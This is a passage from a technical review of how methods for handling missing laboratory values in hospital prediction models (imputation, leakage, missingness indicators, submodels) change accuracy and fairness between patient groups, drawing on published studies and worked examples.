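| Random draws, outcome left out | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| Random draws, outcome included | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 |

When missing values are imputed by random draws from a model that omits the outcome, the draws add variation unrelated to the outcome, which pulls the predictor's coefficient toward zero. An early version of QRISK, the cardiovascular model, had this problem. Its coefficient for the cholesterol ratio was 0.00 in both women and men, although cholesterol is a known risk factor. When the developers included the outcome in the imputation, the coefficients rose to 3.22 in women and 3.30 in men.

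The slope flattens more in groups with more missing values. In the simplest case, where values are missing completely at random and imputed values are drawn from the recorded ones, the slope falls by the share of values that are missing. A group missing 30% of its lactate values would keep 70% of the slope, and a group missing 60% would keep 40%.

The argument against including the outcome is that nobody knows it when the hospital makes the prediction. If the developer uses it to fill gaps in the test data, the filled-in values contain information about who died, and the model looks better than it is. This is a form of leakage, meaning that information unavailable in real use gets into the test.

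Leakage can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose group A is missing 20% of its lactates and group B is missing 50%. Among patients who die, the model flags 60% of those with a recorded lactate. It flags 90% of those whose lactate the developer imputed using the outcome, but only 30% of those whose lactate the hospital imputes without the outcome.

| | FNR, group A | FNR, group B |
|---|---|---|
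| Test data imputed using the outcome | 34% | 25% |
| Real use, outcome unknown | 46% | 55% |

The model seems to work better for B in the test but works worse for B in the hospital, because B has more imputed values and so gains more from the leak.

Fitting the imputation regressions on training and test patients together causes a milder leak. To imitate real-time prediction, *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* fitted its regressions on the training data only and left out the outcome.

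The advice to include the outcome therefore conflicts with how hospitals use models. Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022) examined this conflict in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, using a simulation with 864 combinations of settings, 200 runs of each and 10,000 patients per run. They compared multiple imputation with regression imputation, their name for the best-guess method.

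If the hospital will have complete data for every patient, the recommended method is multiple imputation during development, with the outcome included in the imputation model. When the hospital would also have to impute, predictions were better calibrated if the developer left the outcome out of imputation in both development and deployment, even though this biased the coefficients. This is probably because an imputed value, such as a lactate level, is partly noise and should get less weight, and the values imputed at the hospital will be just as noisy. Regression imputation performed poorly whenever it used the outcome.

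The model uses the same weight for a predictor's recorded and imputed values, so a weight suited to patients with many missing values may be too small for patients with complete records. Sisk and colleagues didn't examine whether this makes the model's performance differ between demographic groups. Their simulation had no such groups and only two predictors, one of them incomplete.

### Best guesses, neighbours and neural networks

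Regression imputation is easier to use than MICE because the hospital only has to store the equations. In the simulation, it performed about as well as multiple imputation when the outcome was left out of the imputation model, but it failed worse when the developer wrongly included the outcome.

Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the patients whose recorded values are most similar to the patient's and averages their results for the missing test. In the example of tests A and B, nearly all the neighbours of a minority patient with an A of 5 would come from the majority, so the estimate would again be close to 7.

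Random forests can find different relationships in different groups without anyone specifying them, but they still need enough patients from the minority group and a variable that identifies the group or stands in for it. missForest, a random forest method, is popular because it predicts average values very well. But Näf, Grzesiak and Scornet (2025), in *How to rank imputation methods?*, argue that it distorts the distribution of the data, as do other methods that fill in a best guess.

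Learned imputers are mostly neural networks. A developer hides some recorded values, trains the network to reconstruct them from the rest, and then uses it to estimate the values that are actually missing. The network can use the timing of tests and complicated relationships between them. But training usually minimises the average error over all hidden values, so groups with few patients or few tests have little influence on the network, as in the pooled regression.

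### Imputation errors by race and sex

Two 2025 studies checked whether learned imputers are equally accurate for different groups. Neither tested whether the differences carried over to predictions about patients. Later comparisons of MICE and other methods show that this happens in some cases but not others.

In *Representation Learning of Lab Values via Masked AutoEncoder* (2025), Restrepo, Wu and colleagues trained a neural network, Lab-MAE, to estimate the results of the 100 most common laboratory tests in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. They trained it on 1.4 million hospital stays. To evaluate it, they hid the results of one test at a time in 100,000 later stays and compared its estimates with the true values. Lab-MAE had a smaller typical error than XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, for 89 of the 100 tests.

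The researchers also compared White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other patients on the 20 most common tests. They claim equitable performance across demographic groups in the abstract, but their results don't support this. Accuracy varied significantly by test and racial group, and for certain tests it was consistently higher for Asian and White patients. This suggests that a more accurate imputer can still leave racial differences in place.

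The design also makes the estimates look more accurate than they would be in a hospital. Lab-MAE explained 99.8% of the variation in haemoglobin, but haemoglobin is the red cell count multiplied by the average amount of haemoglobin per cell, and both were among the inputs. In practice, a patient missing one of these three values is usually missing all of them, because the blood count was never done. For glucose and magnesium, which can't be calculated from other tests, Lab-MAE explained less than half of the variation. Restrepo and colleagues also excluded stays with fewer than 17 recorded values from the training data, so the network learned little from the patients with the most gaps.

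*Uncovering Algorithmic Fairness in Deep Learning–Based Imputation of Multivariate Clinical Time Series* (Muniz, Lima and colleagues) compared five neural networks that fill gaps in hourly measurements. The title refers to heart failure patients, but the methods section describes a public dataset of 12,000 intensive care patients, of whom the team removed only 12. The team hid 10% of values completely at random and measured each network's mean absolute error, the average size of its mistakes.

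They measured fairness with the Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here, the Lorenz curve plots the share of the total error that comes from the smallest 10% of errors, the smallest 20%, and so on. The Gini coefficient summarises the curve in one number, which is 0 if all errors are equal and approaches 1 if a few values account for nearly all the error.

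| Network | Mean absolute error | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| SAITS | 0.241 | 0.615 |
| BRITS | 0.270 | 0.639 |
| USGAN | 0.276 | 0.576 |
| GPVAE | 0.452 | 0.507 |
| MRNN | 0.672 | 0.439 |

Muniz and colleagues conclude that a network with a low average error isn't necessarily fair, and that the more accurate networks tend to be less fair. (They name SAITS as the least fair in the abstract, but BRITS has the highest Gini coefficient.) The first conclusion is right, but the second depends on a Gini coefficient calculated over individual hidden values, regardless of whose they are.

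Suppose one network makes errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 on four values, and another makes an error of 0.9 on each. The first has a Gini coefficient of 0.5 and the second has 0, so the second counts as fairer even though it is no better for anyone, which is another case of levelling down.

The errors by sex are more informative and give a different picture. For AST, a liver test, SAITS had an error of 0.15 for women and 0.09 for men. MRNN, supposedly the fairest network, had errors of 0.60 and 0.41, a difference between the sexes about three times as large. All five networks had larger errors for women on cholesterol and AST, and for men on urine output. The cholesterol differences are uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide and overlap, while the urine output differences are small but clearer.

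The paper also gives overall missing rates of 45% for men and 35% for women, but these figures are unreliable. For cholesterol, the rates for men and women add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that the team divided each sex's missing values by the total for both sexes. Dividing by each sex's own total would give an overall missing rate of about 80% for both men and women.

### What hidden values can't show

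Both studies hid values that staff had measured. This is the usual way to test an imputer because the true values are known, but it leaves out the patients for whom imputation matters most, those whose values were never measured.

Suppose that, among otherwise similar patients, recorded lactates average 2 in both groups. The true lactates of untested patients also average 2 in group A, but they average 3 in group B because staff overlook some of B's sick patients. If a developer tests an imputer by hiding recorded values, one that fills in 2 shows no bias in either group. For the patients who really lack a result, its estimates are unbiased in group A but average 1 too low in group B.

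Yang, Suen and Chen (2025), in *Masking criteria for selecting an imputation model*, worked out which imputer scores best when the developer hides one recorded value at a time and checks how closely the imputer recovers it. The best-scoring imputer fills each gap with the average result of patients who had the medical test and whose other recorded data are the same. That average is right for untested patients only if, among patients with the same other recorded data, having the test is unrelated to its result. The score also favours a single best guess over random draws, even when the draws reproduce the spread of the data correctly.

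A hidden-value test can mislead even if the data are MAR. Näf and colleagues give an example with three variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first is missing in a third of records, purely by chance, so its missing values average 0.5. But the second is more likely to be present when the first is high. In records where all three are present, the first therefore averages 0.67, and a hidden-value test on those records favours an imputer whose values are too high. The same could happen in a hospital where doctors order a second lab test when the result of the first is high.

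Hiding values at random is also a problem because real gaps aren't random. *How Deep is your Guess?* (2024), a survey of neural networks for imputing health records, found that developers had tested all of them this way, even those designed for data missing not at random. The survey covers all five networks in the Brazilian comparison. *Fed-ReMasker* (2026) still relies mainly on values missing completely at random for its tests.

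Some researchers now test imputers by hiding values in more realistic patterns, which can change which method performs best. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) tests its imputer on 11 patterns, nine of them MNAR. Poette, Mouysset and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking imputation strategies for missing time-series data in critical care*, copied the gaps that occur in MIMIC-IV, such as those from disconnected sensors, and found that their conclusions depended on the pattern as well as the method. *Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of 11 imputers on clinical signals with realistic gaps, in which drawing a straight line between the neighbouring measurements outperformed all 11.

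A developer can improve the evaluation by hiding bundles of tests together, copying each group's pattern of gaps, and reporting the error for each group. But the developer can only hide values that somebody measured, so the evaluation can't show what an untested patient's result would have been. Jeanselme and colleagues point out that prediction performance, unlike reconstruction error, can be checked. The hospital knows which patients died even if nobody measured their lactate, so the developer can compare imputation methods by how well the resulting models predict death in each group.

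## Letting the model use the fact that a value is missing

Knowing whether a doctor ordered a test can reveal a lot about a patient, even without the result. At Duke University Hospital, Sun and colleagues found that staff had measured lactate at some point in 40% of the patients who died on the ward or moved to intensive care, but in only 14% of the others. For arterial pH, another blood test, the figures were 53% and 12%. Staff probably did some of these tests when the patient was already visibly getting worse.

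A developer can include whether a value is missing as an input to the model, which then uses doctors' decisions about which tests to order as a predictor. If doctors recognise illness less readily in one group, the model will reproduce that difference too.

### How a model uses a gap

The simplest way is to add a missingness indicator. In the earlier lactate model, filling in the median of 1.5 gave every untested patient a risk of 14%. Suppose that only 8% of untested patients die. With an indicator, the fitted formula becomes

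log-odds = −3 + 0.8 × lactate − 0.64 × missing

where "missing" is 1 for patients without a result and 0 for the rest. An untested patient now has log-odds of −2.44, which is a risk of 8%. If the developer had filled in 2.2, the indicator's weight would have been −1.20 and the risk would still be 8%, so the substituted value no longer matters. Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, point out that this amounts to letting the model choose the substitute. Here it is a lactate of 0.7.

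A missingness indicator raises or lowers the predicted risk by a fixed amount on the log-odds scale, but it doesn't change the weights of the other tests. Creatinine, for example, might deserve more weight when there is no lactate result. Pattern submodels allow for this by fitting a separate model for each combination of available tests. With lactate and creatinine there are four models (both tests, lactate only, creatinine only, neither), and each new patient gets the one that matches their record.

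Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, recommend fitting each submodel only to patients with exactly that combination of available predictors. The creatinine-only model could also use patients who have both creatinine and lactate results, but they are probably sicker, because a doctor wanted their lactate too. Mercaldo and Blume accept including such patients when a combination has fewer than about two patients per predictor. They tried the method on 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients, who had only 23 of the 1,024 possible combinations. It did no better than multiple imputation until they changed the outcome to make the absence of one measurement more informative.

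Submodels for rare combinations of missing values are unreliable, a problem that *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) describes as common in small datasets. Mercaldo and Blume consider the effect on overall error often negligible because so few patients are involved. It may not be negligible for a demographic group that makes up most of those patients. Feng and colleagues suggest merging combinations into clusters and requiring each cluster to contain enough people from every group.

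A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether lactate is above 2. *XGBoost* (2016) presents a popular tree-based algorithm that tries sending patients without a value down each branch and keeps the branch that gives better predictions. A related method, missing incorporated in attribute, can also separate patients with a result from those without one.

Suppose 100 patients have a lactate above 2 and 40 of them die, while 200 have a lower lactate and 10 die. Another 300 have no result, and 30 of those die. Their 10% death rate is closer to the low-lactate patients' 5% than to the high-lactate patients' 40%, so the algorithm puts them in the low branch, where the combined risk is 8%. If 60 of the untested patients belong to group B and 18 of them die, their risk is 30%, but they go down the low branch with the other untested patients. Later splits can separate them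 only if there are enough of them and the data contain something that identifies them.

### Effects on overall accuracy

Catoire and colleagues explain why these methods can outperform imputation. A patient's risk given the recorded values may differ from their risk given both those values and which ones are missing. MICE is meant to estimate the first, while missingness indicators, submodels and trees that handle missing values are meant to estimate the second. The second uses more information, so it allows more accurate predictions as long as doctors keep ordering tests in the same way.

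Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases*, compared 12 methods on 13 prediction tasks. The data came from a French trauma registry, UK Biobank, MIMIC-III and a US health survey, and all the prediction models were tree-based. The table gives each imputation method's average rank for accuracy, from 1 (best) to 12 (worst).

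| Imputation method | With indicators | Without indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Median | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Chained regressions, as in MICE | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.9 | 11.5 |

Adding an indicator for missing values improved every method, and mean imputation with an indicator ranked above chained regressions. Trees that handled missing values directly ranked 4.3 on average and took much less computing time. The ranks exaggerate the differences, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe these trees as only a small but systematic improvement over imputation.

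Larger gains from missingness indicators need scrutiny. In *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis*, they raised one model's AUC from 0.754 to 0.841. The indicators for AFP and PIVKA-II, two markers of liver cancer, were among the most useful. Doctors screen patients with cirrhosis for liver cancer, so the model may partly have been detecting a diagnosis doctors had already made.

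In a recent hospital study, Sun and colleagues compared several ways of handling missing values, using three kinds of model on the Duke data. Filling in missing values with predictive mean matching, a form of MICE, gave the lowest AUC with all three. The best model overall was a neural network that reads a patient's data in time order, and its two best methods both marked which values were missing. One labeled each test low, normal, high or unknown, and the other let the network learn its own code for a missing value.

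Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of handling missing data when predicting whether staff would be able to remove a child's breathing tube 12 hours later. They took the records of 886 children on breathing machines in intensive care in San Francisco, filled the gaps, and then removed values by several rules to make 300 datasets. Carrying the last value forward generally worked best, and trees that handled gaps themselves did almost as well on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a model gets right. The share of missing values mattered more than the rule for removing them. Carrying values forward may have had an unfair advantage because the team had used neighbouring values to fill the original gaps, but it also did well on values that were never missing.

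The study left out missingness indicators because other researchers had warned that they stop working when hospital practice changes. It therefore can't show whether indicators would have helped. The tree models could also gain less from the missing values than they would in a hospital, because rules rather than doctors' decisions determined which values were missing.

Neither study compared performance between demographic groups. Digitale and colleagues included only 67 Black children and used a quarter of the data for testing, so a comparison would have been very uncertain. Sun and colleagues included more than 31,000 Black patients and used race and sex as predictors, but they reported AUCs only for all patients together.

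The outcome would also have made a group comparison hard to interpret. It was recorded for 3.1% of Black patients and 5.7% of White patients, and it includes transfer to intensive care, which doctors decide on. If doctors overlook a patient who is getting worse, the patient may get neither the test nor the transfer. A model that treats a missing test as a sign of low risk would then appear correct for that patient.

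Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021) examined subgroups in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, but only by age and type of intensive care unit. Missingness indicators raised the overall AUC for death in hospital from 0.830 to 0.842. The AUC rose from 0.786 to 0.801 among patients over 75 but fell from 0.852 to 0.847 among those aged 35 or younger, although chance could explain differences this small. For predicting a short stay, the indicators raised the AUC by 0.155 in the youngest group and by 0.007 among patients aged 55 to 65.

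Indicators don't always help. When Singh and colleagues predicted sepsis every hour instead of once at the end of the stay, adding indicators lowered the AUC from 0.766 to 0.757. The model with indicators caught some cases earlier but raised more false alarms. Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, simulated yearly visits by older people at risk of falls and found that indicators made almost no difference. However, they used the outcome to impute the missing values, which causes leakage.

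### When a missing test means different things in two groups

Suppose 20% of patients in each group are sick. Doctors test 20% of the well patients in both groups, but they test 60% of the sick patients in group A and 40% in group B.

| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick and tested | 120 | 80 |
| Sick and untested | 80 | 120 |
| Well and tested | 160 | 160 |
| Well and untested | 640 | 640 |
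| True risk if tested | 43% | 33% |
| True risk if untested | 11% | 16% |

A model trained on 9,000 patients from A and 1,000 from B, with the indicator as its only predictor, estimates a risk of 12% for untested patients and 42% for tested patients. These estimates are about right for A. In B, the model understates risk by about a quarter for untested patients and overstates it for tested ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so B's average predicted risk is 18.9%, close to the true 20%. A developer who checked only the average would think the model was well calibrated for B.

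If the hospital flags patients with a risk of 20% or more, it flags everyone with a test, and the false negative rate is 40% in A and 60% in B.

Giving the indicator a different weight in each group corrects the predicted risks but doesn't change who gets flagged. Untested patients in B now have a predicted risk of 16%, still below the threshold, so the FNR stays at 60%. To find the other sick patients in B, the model needs more information about them, such as vital signs.

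Real differences can go in the other direction. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) reports which patients had laboratory results within three hours in about 78,000 hospital visits. Overall, 79.4% of Black patients and 84.9% of White patients had them, but among patients who later died or needed intensive care, the figures were 97% and 96%. The racial gap was almost entirely among patients who had neither outcome.

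From these rounded figures, about 0.4% of untested Black patients and 0.7% of untested White patients had the outcome, so a missing result was, if anything, more reassuring for Black patients. The figure for Black patients is based on only about four patients, far too few to be sure. A developer therefore can't tell from the overall testing rates which group an indicator will disadvantage.

### The case against withholding the indicator

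Leaving out the indicator would close the gap in the example by levelling down, making both groups worse off. Without it, the model has no information and predicts a 20% risk for everyone. If the hospital still has room to flag 27.6% of patients, it has to choose them at random and misses about 72% of the sick patients in each group, compared with 40% in A and 60% in B when the model uses the indicator.

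This argument depends on doctors' decisions being informative in both groups. Suppose doctors in group B test 20% of sick patients and 20% of well ones, so being tested is unrelated to being sick. The hospital now flags 27.2% of all patients. Using the indicator, it misses 80% of B's sick patients, compared with about 73% if it flags the same number of patients at random. In this example, the indicator helps B only if the percentage of B's sick patients who are tested is higher than the percentage of all patients who are flagged. A real model has other predictors, so the developer has to measure each group's results with and without the indicator.

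Feng and colleagues give a general argument for keeping the information that a value is missing. They study models trained under equalised odds, a fairness constraint that limits how much false negative and false positive rates can differ between groups. They prove that for any loss of accuracy smaller than a third, there is a dataset with one incomplete predictor on which imputing the missing values reduces accuracy by at least that much, whatever the imputation method and however much data there is. This happens because imputation erases the difference between recorded and missing values.

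The theorem shows that such datasets exist but not how common they are in hospitals. In experiments on several datasets, though, Feng and colleagues found that adding indicators consistently gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than imputing alone. *Fairness without Imputation* takes a similar approach, using decision trees that handle missing values and are trained to satisfy a fairness constraint, but Feng and colleagues note that training them can take a lot of computing.

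### When ordering habits change

A model that uses missingness depends on how doctors order tests, and their habits can change after the hospital introduces the model. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated this with 20,000 artificial patients. Doctors in the simulation tended to test patients at higher risk, and about half of all patients had no result. Groenwold built a model that included an indicator for whether the result was missing, then applied it to 20,000 new patients under four different testing habits.

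| Who gets tested after the model is introduced | AUC | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of patients as before | 0.699 | 0.4 points too low |
| Everyone | 0.663 | 10.4 points too high |
| A random half | 0.541 | 2.4 points too low |
| Nobody | 0.500 | 15.1 points too low |

When everyone gets tested, the model overestimates risk because it learned how results relate to risk from patients whom doctors had chosen to test. When a random half get tested, whether a result is missing is unrelated to a patient's risk, but the model still predicts lower risk for untested patients.

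With multiple imputation, the AUC was 0.663 both when no values were missing and when a random half were. Losing half the values should lower the AUC, so the method's apparent advantage is probably due to leakage from the outcome, which the imputation used.

Changes meant to make care fairer can also make the model's predictions less accurate. If the hospital in the example of groups A and B started testing everyone, the model would give every patient a risk of 42%, although the true average is 20%. If doctors instead began testing B's sick patients as readily as A's, however, the model's predictions would become about right for B.

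The model can change how doctors order tests. Groenwold describes a feedback loop in which doctors learn that a test affects the score and then order it for different reasons. This is more likely with a printed score chart that lists the predictors than with software that runs in the background. In group B, a low score could also reassure a doctor who was undecided about ordering a test, so the patient stays untested and the score stays low.

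*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an alarm for circulatory failure, in actual use in intensive care, that relied partly on how recently staff had ordered laboratory tests, as a sign of their concern. An earlier test had found only a minor effect, but it had excluded the times when blood pressure or lactate was missing, which is when the problem is most likely to appear. The researchers also looked at whether alarms led staff to order more lactate tests, but they caution that an alarm and a test order close together may both be responses to the patient getting worse.

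## What comparisons of methods across patient groups have found

The examples so far show how a method of handling missing values could harm one group of patients. To find out whether it does, researchers have to run several methods on the same patients and compare the results for each group. Few have done this with clinical data. Jeanselme and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, first on simulated patients, where they knew why each value was missing, and then on the Boston intensive care data.

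### Simulated patients

Each simulated patient has two measurements and either has a disease or doesn't. The disease affects the measurements differently in a large majority group and a small minority group. Everyone has the first measurement, but the second can be missing because of one of the three mechanisms described earlier: limited access to care, guidelines based on other groups, or tests ordered on suspicion.

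Jeanselme and colleagues simulated 100,000 majority patients and 1,000 minority patients and compared five ways of filling in missing values: the average of all patients, the average of each group, MICE, MICE with group membership as an extra predictor, and MICE with group membership and missingness indicators added. After filling in the values, they fitted a logistic regression to predict the disease and calculated the AUC in each group. They repeated this procedure 100 times.

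All five methods had similar overall AUCs. But when data were missing because of limited access to care, the minority group's AUC differed by more than 0.1 between filling in missing values with the overall average and filling them in with group averages. A different method did best under each missing-data mechanism.

In an earlier version of the paper, with a tenth as many patients, the fairer method depended on why data were missing. When access to care was limited, adding group membership to MICE changed the minority's AUC by about 0.1 and gave a smaller gap between the groups. When testing followed guidelines, MICE without group membership gave the smaller gap. When doctors tested on suspicion, Jeanselme and colleagues could not say which was fairer.

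A small example shows how the filled-in value can change a group's AUC so much. Suppose that half of the minority patients have the disease, and that the second measurement is 3 in those with the disease and 1 in those without it. The group average is then 2, but the overall average is 0 because majority patients have lower values. Half of the minority's values are missing regardless of illness, as when a whole group has poor access to care. The model predicts a higher risk for higher values.

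| Pair of minority patients | Share of pairs | Ranking with the group average (2) | Ranking with the overall average (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a recorded value | 25% | Correct | Correct |
| Only the diseased patient has one | 25% | Correct | Correct |
| Only the healthy patient has one | 25% | Correct | Wrong |
| Neither has one | 25% | Tie | Tie |
| AUC | | 0.875 | 0.625 |

Filling in 0 makes every diseased patient without a result look healthier than every healthy patient with one. Filling in the group average avoids this because, in this example, the missing values resemble the recorded ones. If the minority's untested patients differ from its tested patients, the group average can be the worse guess, as in the body mass index example.

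The overall AUC hardly changed, which is unsurprising with so few minority patients. If the disease is equally common in both groups, about 2 in 100 of the pairs that the AUC compares contain one minority patient, and about 1 in 10,000 contain two. Even if the share of correctly ranked pairs fell by 0.1 among all of these, the overall AUC would fall by only 0.002. In any dataset with such a small minority, an unchanged overall AUC is therefore almost no evidence of how well a model performs for that group.

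The simulation shows that the best method can depend on why values are missing, but not how often this happens in hospitals, where all three mechanisms can operate at once. In its version of testing on suspicion, only majority patients have missing values, so it can't show what happens when doctors overlook illness in minority patients.

### Death in intensive care

Jeanselme and colleagues then compared the methods on the intensive care mortality model from the running example.

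| Method | Overall AUC |
|---|---|
| Average of all patients | 0.745 |
| Separate averages for Black and non-Black patients | 0.744 |
| MICE | 0.736 |
| MICE with missingness indicators | 0.785 |

MICE did slightly worse than filling in the same average for everybody, although it takes far more work. The missingness indicators raised the AUC by about 0.05, compared with the 0.012 that Singh and colleagues found for deaths in hospital. The larger gain may have come from differences in testing, since the audit of the same data found that patients who died had results for fewer different tests than survivors.

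The first two methods are the pair described in the first section, whose FNR gaps between Black and other patients went in opposite directions.

The ranking of the methods also depended on which groups the researchers compared. The method with the smallest AUC gap by ethnicity had the largest gap by insurance. This may be a coincidence, because if the two rankings were unrelated, the best of the five methods on one would have a one in five chance of being the worst on the other.

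Chance is a serious concern for the race result too, because the test set was only 10% of the data. If 7% of its patients died and 8% were Black, roughly the averages in the earlier table of test orders, it would contain about 290 Black patients, of whom about 20 died. Each of those deaths would count for 5 percentage points of the FNR, so if a new method moved the predicted risks of two of these patients below the cut-off, the FNR would rise by 10 points.

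The reported intervals come from resampling the test set. They reflect variation in which patients were in the test set but not in the training set, so they understate the true uncertainty.

The data come from one hospital, and the researchers used only one type of model. The differences between methods might be smaller with tree-based models, which are less sensitive to the filled-in values.

For these reasons, the study is better evidence that a developer can't infer group results from the overall AUC than that any particular method is good or bad for Black patients.

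### Referral to palliative care

A second line of research concerns a model that a US health system developed to find hospital patients who might benefit from palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and help patients plan for the end of life. The model predicts death within six months, and a high predicted risk triggers a consultation.

Teeple, Chivers and colleagues first audited the existing model in *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk*, which examined 41,327 adults admitted to three urban hospitals in 2017. The table shows some of the results when a predicted risk of 30% triggers a consultation.

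| Patients | FNR | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | 38.4% | 15.9% | 0.812 |
| Black | 43.3% | 9.9% | 0.823 |
| Hispanic | 60.3% | 9.2% | 0.813 |
| Oldest quarter (over 71) | 37.8% | 28.7% | 0.723 |
| Youngest quarter (under 48) | 71.0% | 2.2% | 0.798 |

The share of deaths that the model missed was 4.9 percentage points higher among Black patients than among white patients (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 7.8). The AUC was about the same for white, Black and Hispanic patients, and calibration did not differ consistently between the groups. A developer who checked only AUC and calibration would probably have concluded that the model treated the groups equally.

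Age may explain much of the difference. The model ranks young patients by risk more accurately than old ones, but it misses nearly twice the share of their deaths, because few young patients have a predicted risk as high as 30%. Black patients in the study were younger than white patients on average, and Teeple and colleagues consider age a possible reason for the difference. This resembles the case of group C in the first section, whose FNR was high even though every predicted risk was correct.

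In the dissertation that followed, Teeple compared ways of handling missing laboratory results in a mortality model for palliative care, including missingness indicators, multiple imputation and pattern submodels. None of them eliminated the existing disparities between Black and white patients. Missingness indicators produced the largest disparities, which would direct more palliative care to white patients.

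If the gap comes mostly from age, that would explain why no method removed it, since filling in laboratory results doesn't change patients' ages. The difference between the methods is more informative because each comparison uses the same patients, with the same ages. The methods may differ because a missing test means something different in the two groups, as in the example where doctors tested 60% of sick patients in group A and 40% in group B.

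The gap could have widened because the indicators helped the model find more white patients who were dying while changing little for Black patients, which would be a reason to look for extra information about Black patients. It could also have widened because the model missed more Black patients who were dying, which would be a reason to drop the indicators. The result comes from a single health system, so it is a reason to check indicators by group but not enough to rule them out.

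### Similar accuracy, different patients

Many studies have too few patients per group to compare methods across groups. Researchers can still check whether two methods with similar accuracy flag the same patients. If they don't, one group could gain while another loses.

Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, compared ten ways of handling missing data in the hourly records of 40,336 intensive care patients from hospital systems in Boston and Atlanta. About 72% of the values were missing. The team trained the same tree-based algorithm, XGBoost, to predict sepsis once with each of nine imputation methods and once with the gaps left for the algorithm to handle. They then flagged the 10% of test patients with the highest predicted risk, 1,211 patients for each method.

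The team measured agreement with the Jaccard index, J, the number of patients on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Because the lists are the same length, the share of patients on one list who are also on the other is 2J / (1 + J).

| Methods compared | AUCs | Jaccard index | Share of one list also on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE and MIDA (neural networks) | 0.794 and 0.794 | 0.750 | 86% |
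| Mean and SAITS (neural network) | 0.804 and 0.802 | 0.620 | 77% |
| MICE and GRU-D (neural network) | 0.797 and 0.786 | 0.605 | 75% |
| BRITS and MAE (neural networks) | 0.797 and 0.788 | 0.518 | 68% |
| Last value carried forward and SAITS | 0.816 and 0.802 | 0.446 | 62% |
| Last value carried forward and MAE | 0.816 and 0.788 | 0.399 | 57% |

The difference in AUC between the imputation methods BRITS and MAE was too small to distinguish from chance, yet about a third of the patients flagged with one method were not flagged with the other. Carrying the last value forward gave the highest AUC, and the patients it flagged differed most from those flagged with the other methods. The pattern was similar in Boston and Atlanta.

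Some of this disagreement probably has nothing to do with how good the imputed values are. DAE and MIDA are nearly the same network, except that MIDA averages five runs with different random noise, but their lists still differ by 14%. The team trained each model with a single random seed and didn't measure how much the list changes when the same method runs twice. Variation between runs could therefore account for a good part of the smaller differences in the table, though it is unlikely to explain the 38% to 43% for carrying values forward.

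Switching from MIDA to carrying values forward replaces about 490 of the 1,211 flagged patients. About 80% of all the patients who gain or lose an alert don't have sepsis, but their false alarms still matter for fairness because each one takes up staff time and can lead to unnecessary tests or antibiotics.

Switching from MIDA to carrying values forward also changes which patients with sepsis the model flags. Of the 880 in the test set, the model flagged 111 only when values were carried forward and 74 only with MIDA. The switch therefore lowers the overall FNR from 63% to 59% but changes the result for 185 patients.

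The switch could lower the FNR for some demographic groups and raise it for others, depending on who these 185 patients are. Suppose that 200 of the 880 septic patients belong to group B, and that the switch adds 10 of them to the list and drops 30. Group B's FNR then rises by 10 percentage points. Among the other 680 patients, the switch adds 101 and drops 44, so their FNR falls by about 8 points. A developer who looked only at the overall FNR would see it fall by about 4 points. Siddappa and colleagues point out that hospitals could compare alert lists within demographic groups, but they didn't do this themselves, so nobody can tell from their results whether any group gained or lost.

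Carrying values forward deserves particular attention in such a check because it is riskier for groups with fewer repeat tests. Siddappa and colleagues warn that the method may keep old extreme values in use, so a patient with one abnormal result and no later tests keeps a high predicted risk even if they are not getting worse. The patients whom only this method flagged also got their alerts later, a median of five hours before the first hour that counted as sepsis, compared with 22 to 26 hours for patients whom both methods flagged.

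### When the differences between methods shrink

Other comparisons have found that the choice of imputation method matters less once the model has missingness indicators. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) concerns models that predict bloodstream infections in patients with a central line, a catheter in a large vein. Adding indicators improved the results of every imputation method and narrowed the differences between them. Using indicators and imputation together was only minimally better than using indicators alone.

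This fits the earlier finding that a logistic regression with an indicator can in effect learn its own substitute value. But the result is for all patients combined. In Teeple's palliative care comparison, the indicators gave the widest gap between Black and white patients. A developer who adds indicators might find that the choice of imputer no longer affects the overall AUC and conclude that missing data are no longer a problem, even though the indicators could be widening a gap.

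### Comparisons outside medicine

Machine-learning researchers began comparing methods by group before most clinical researchers did, usually by deleting values from complete datasets. According to Jeanselme and colleagues, Zhang and Long showed in 2021 that the choice of imputation method can change the fairness gap when researchers create the missing values artificially. Jeanselme and colleagues themselves asked how such patterns of missing values would arise in medicine.

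The largest comparison covered here is *Still More Shades of Null* (2024), which tested 20,952 combinations of missingness, imputation method and model. No single method was best for all types of missingness. Accuracy, fairness and stability sometimes conflicted, depending on the type of missingness, the imputation method and the kind of model trained afterwards.

In income, credit and reoffending data, Bhatti and colleagues found that the effect of the imputation method on fairness rarely depended on why values were missing. The exceptions were two fairness measures by sex in the income data and one by age in the credit data. On average, deletion remained the fairest method across the mechanisms, while filling in the most common value and using nearest neighbours were the least fair.

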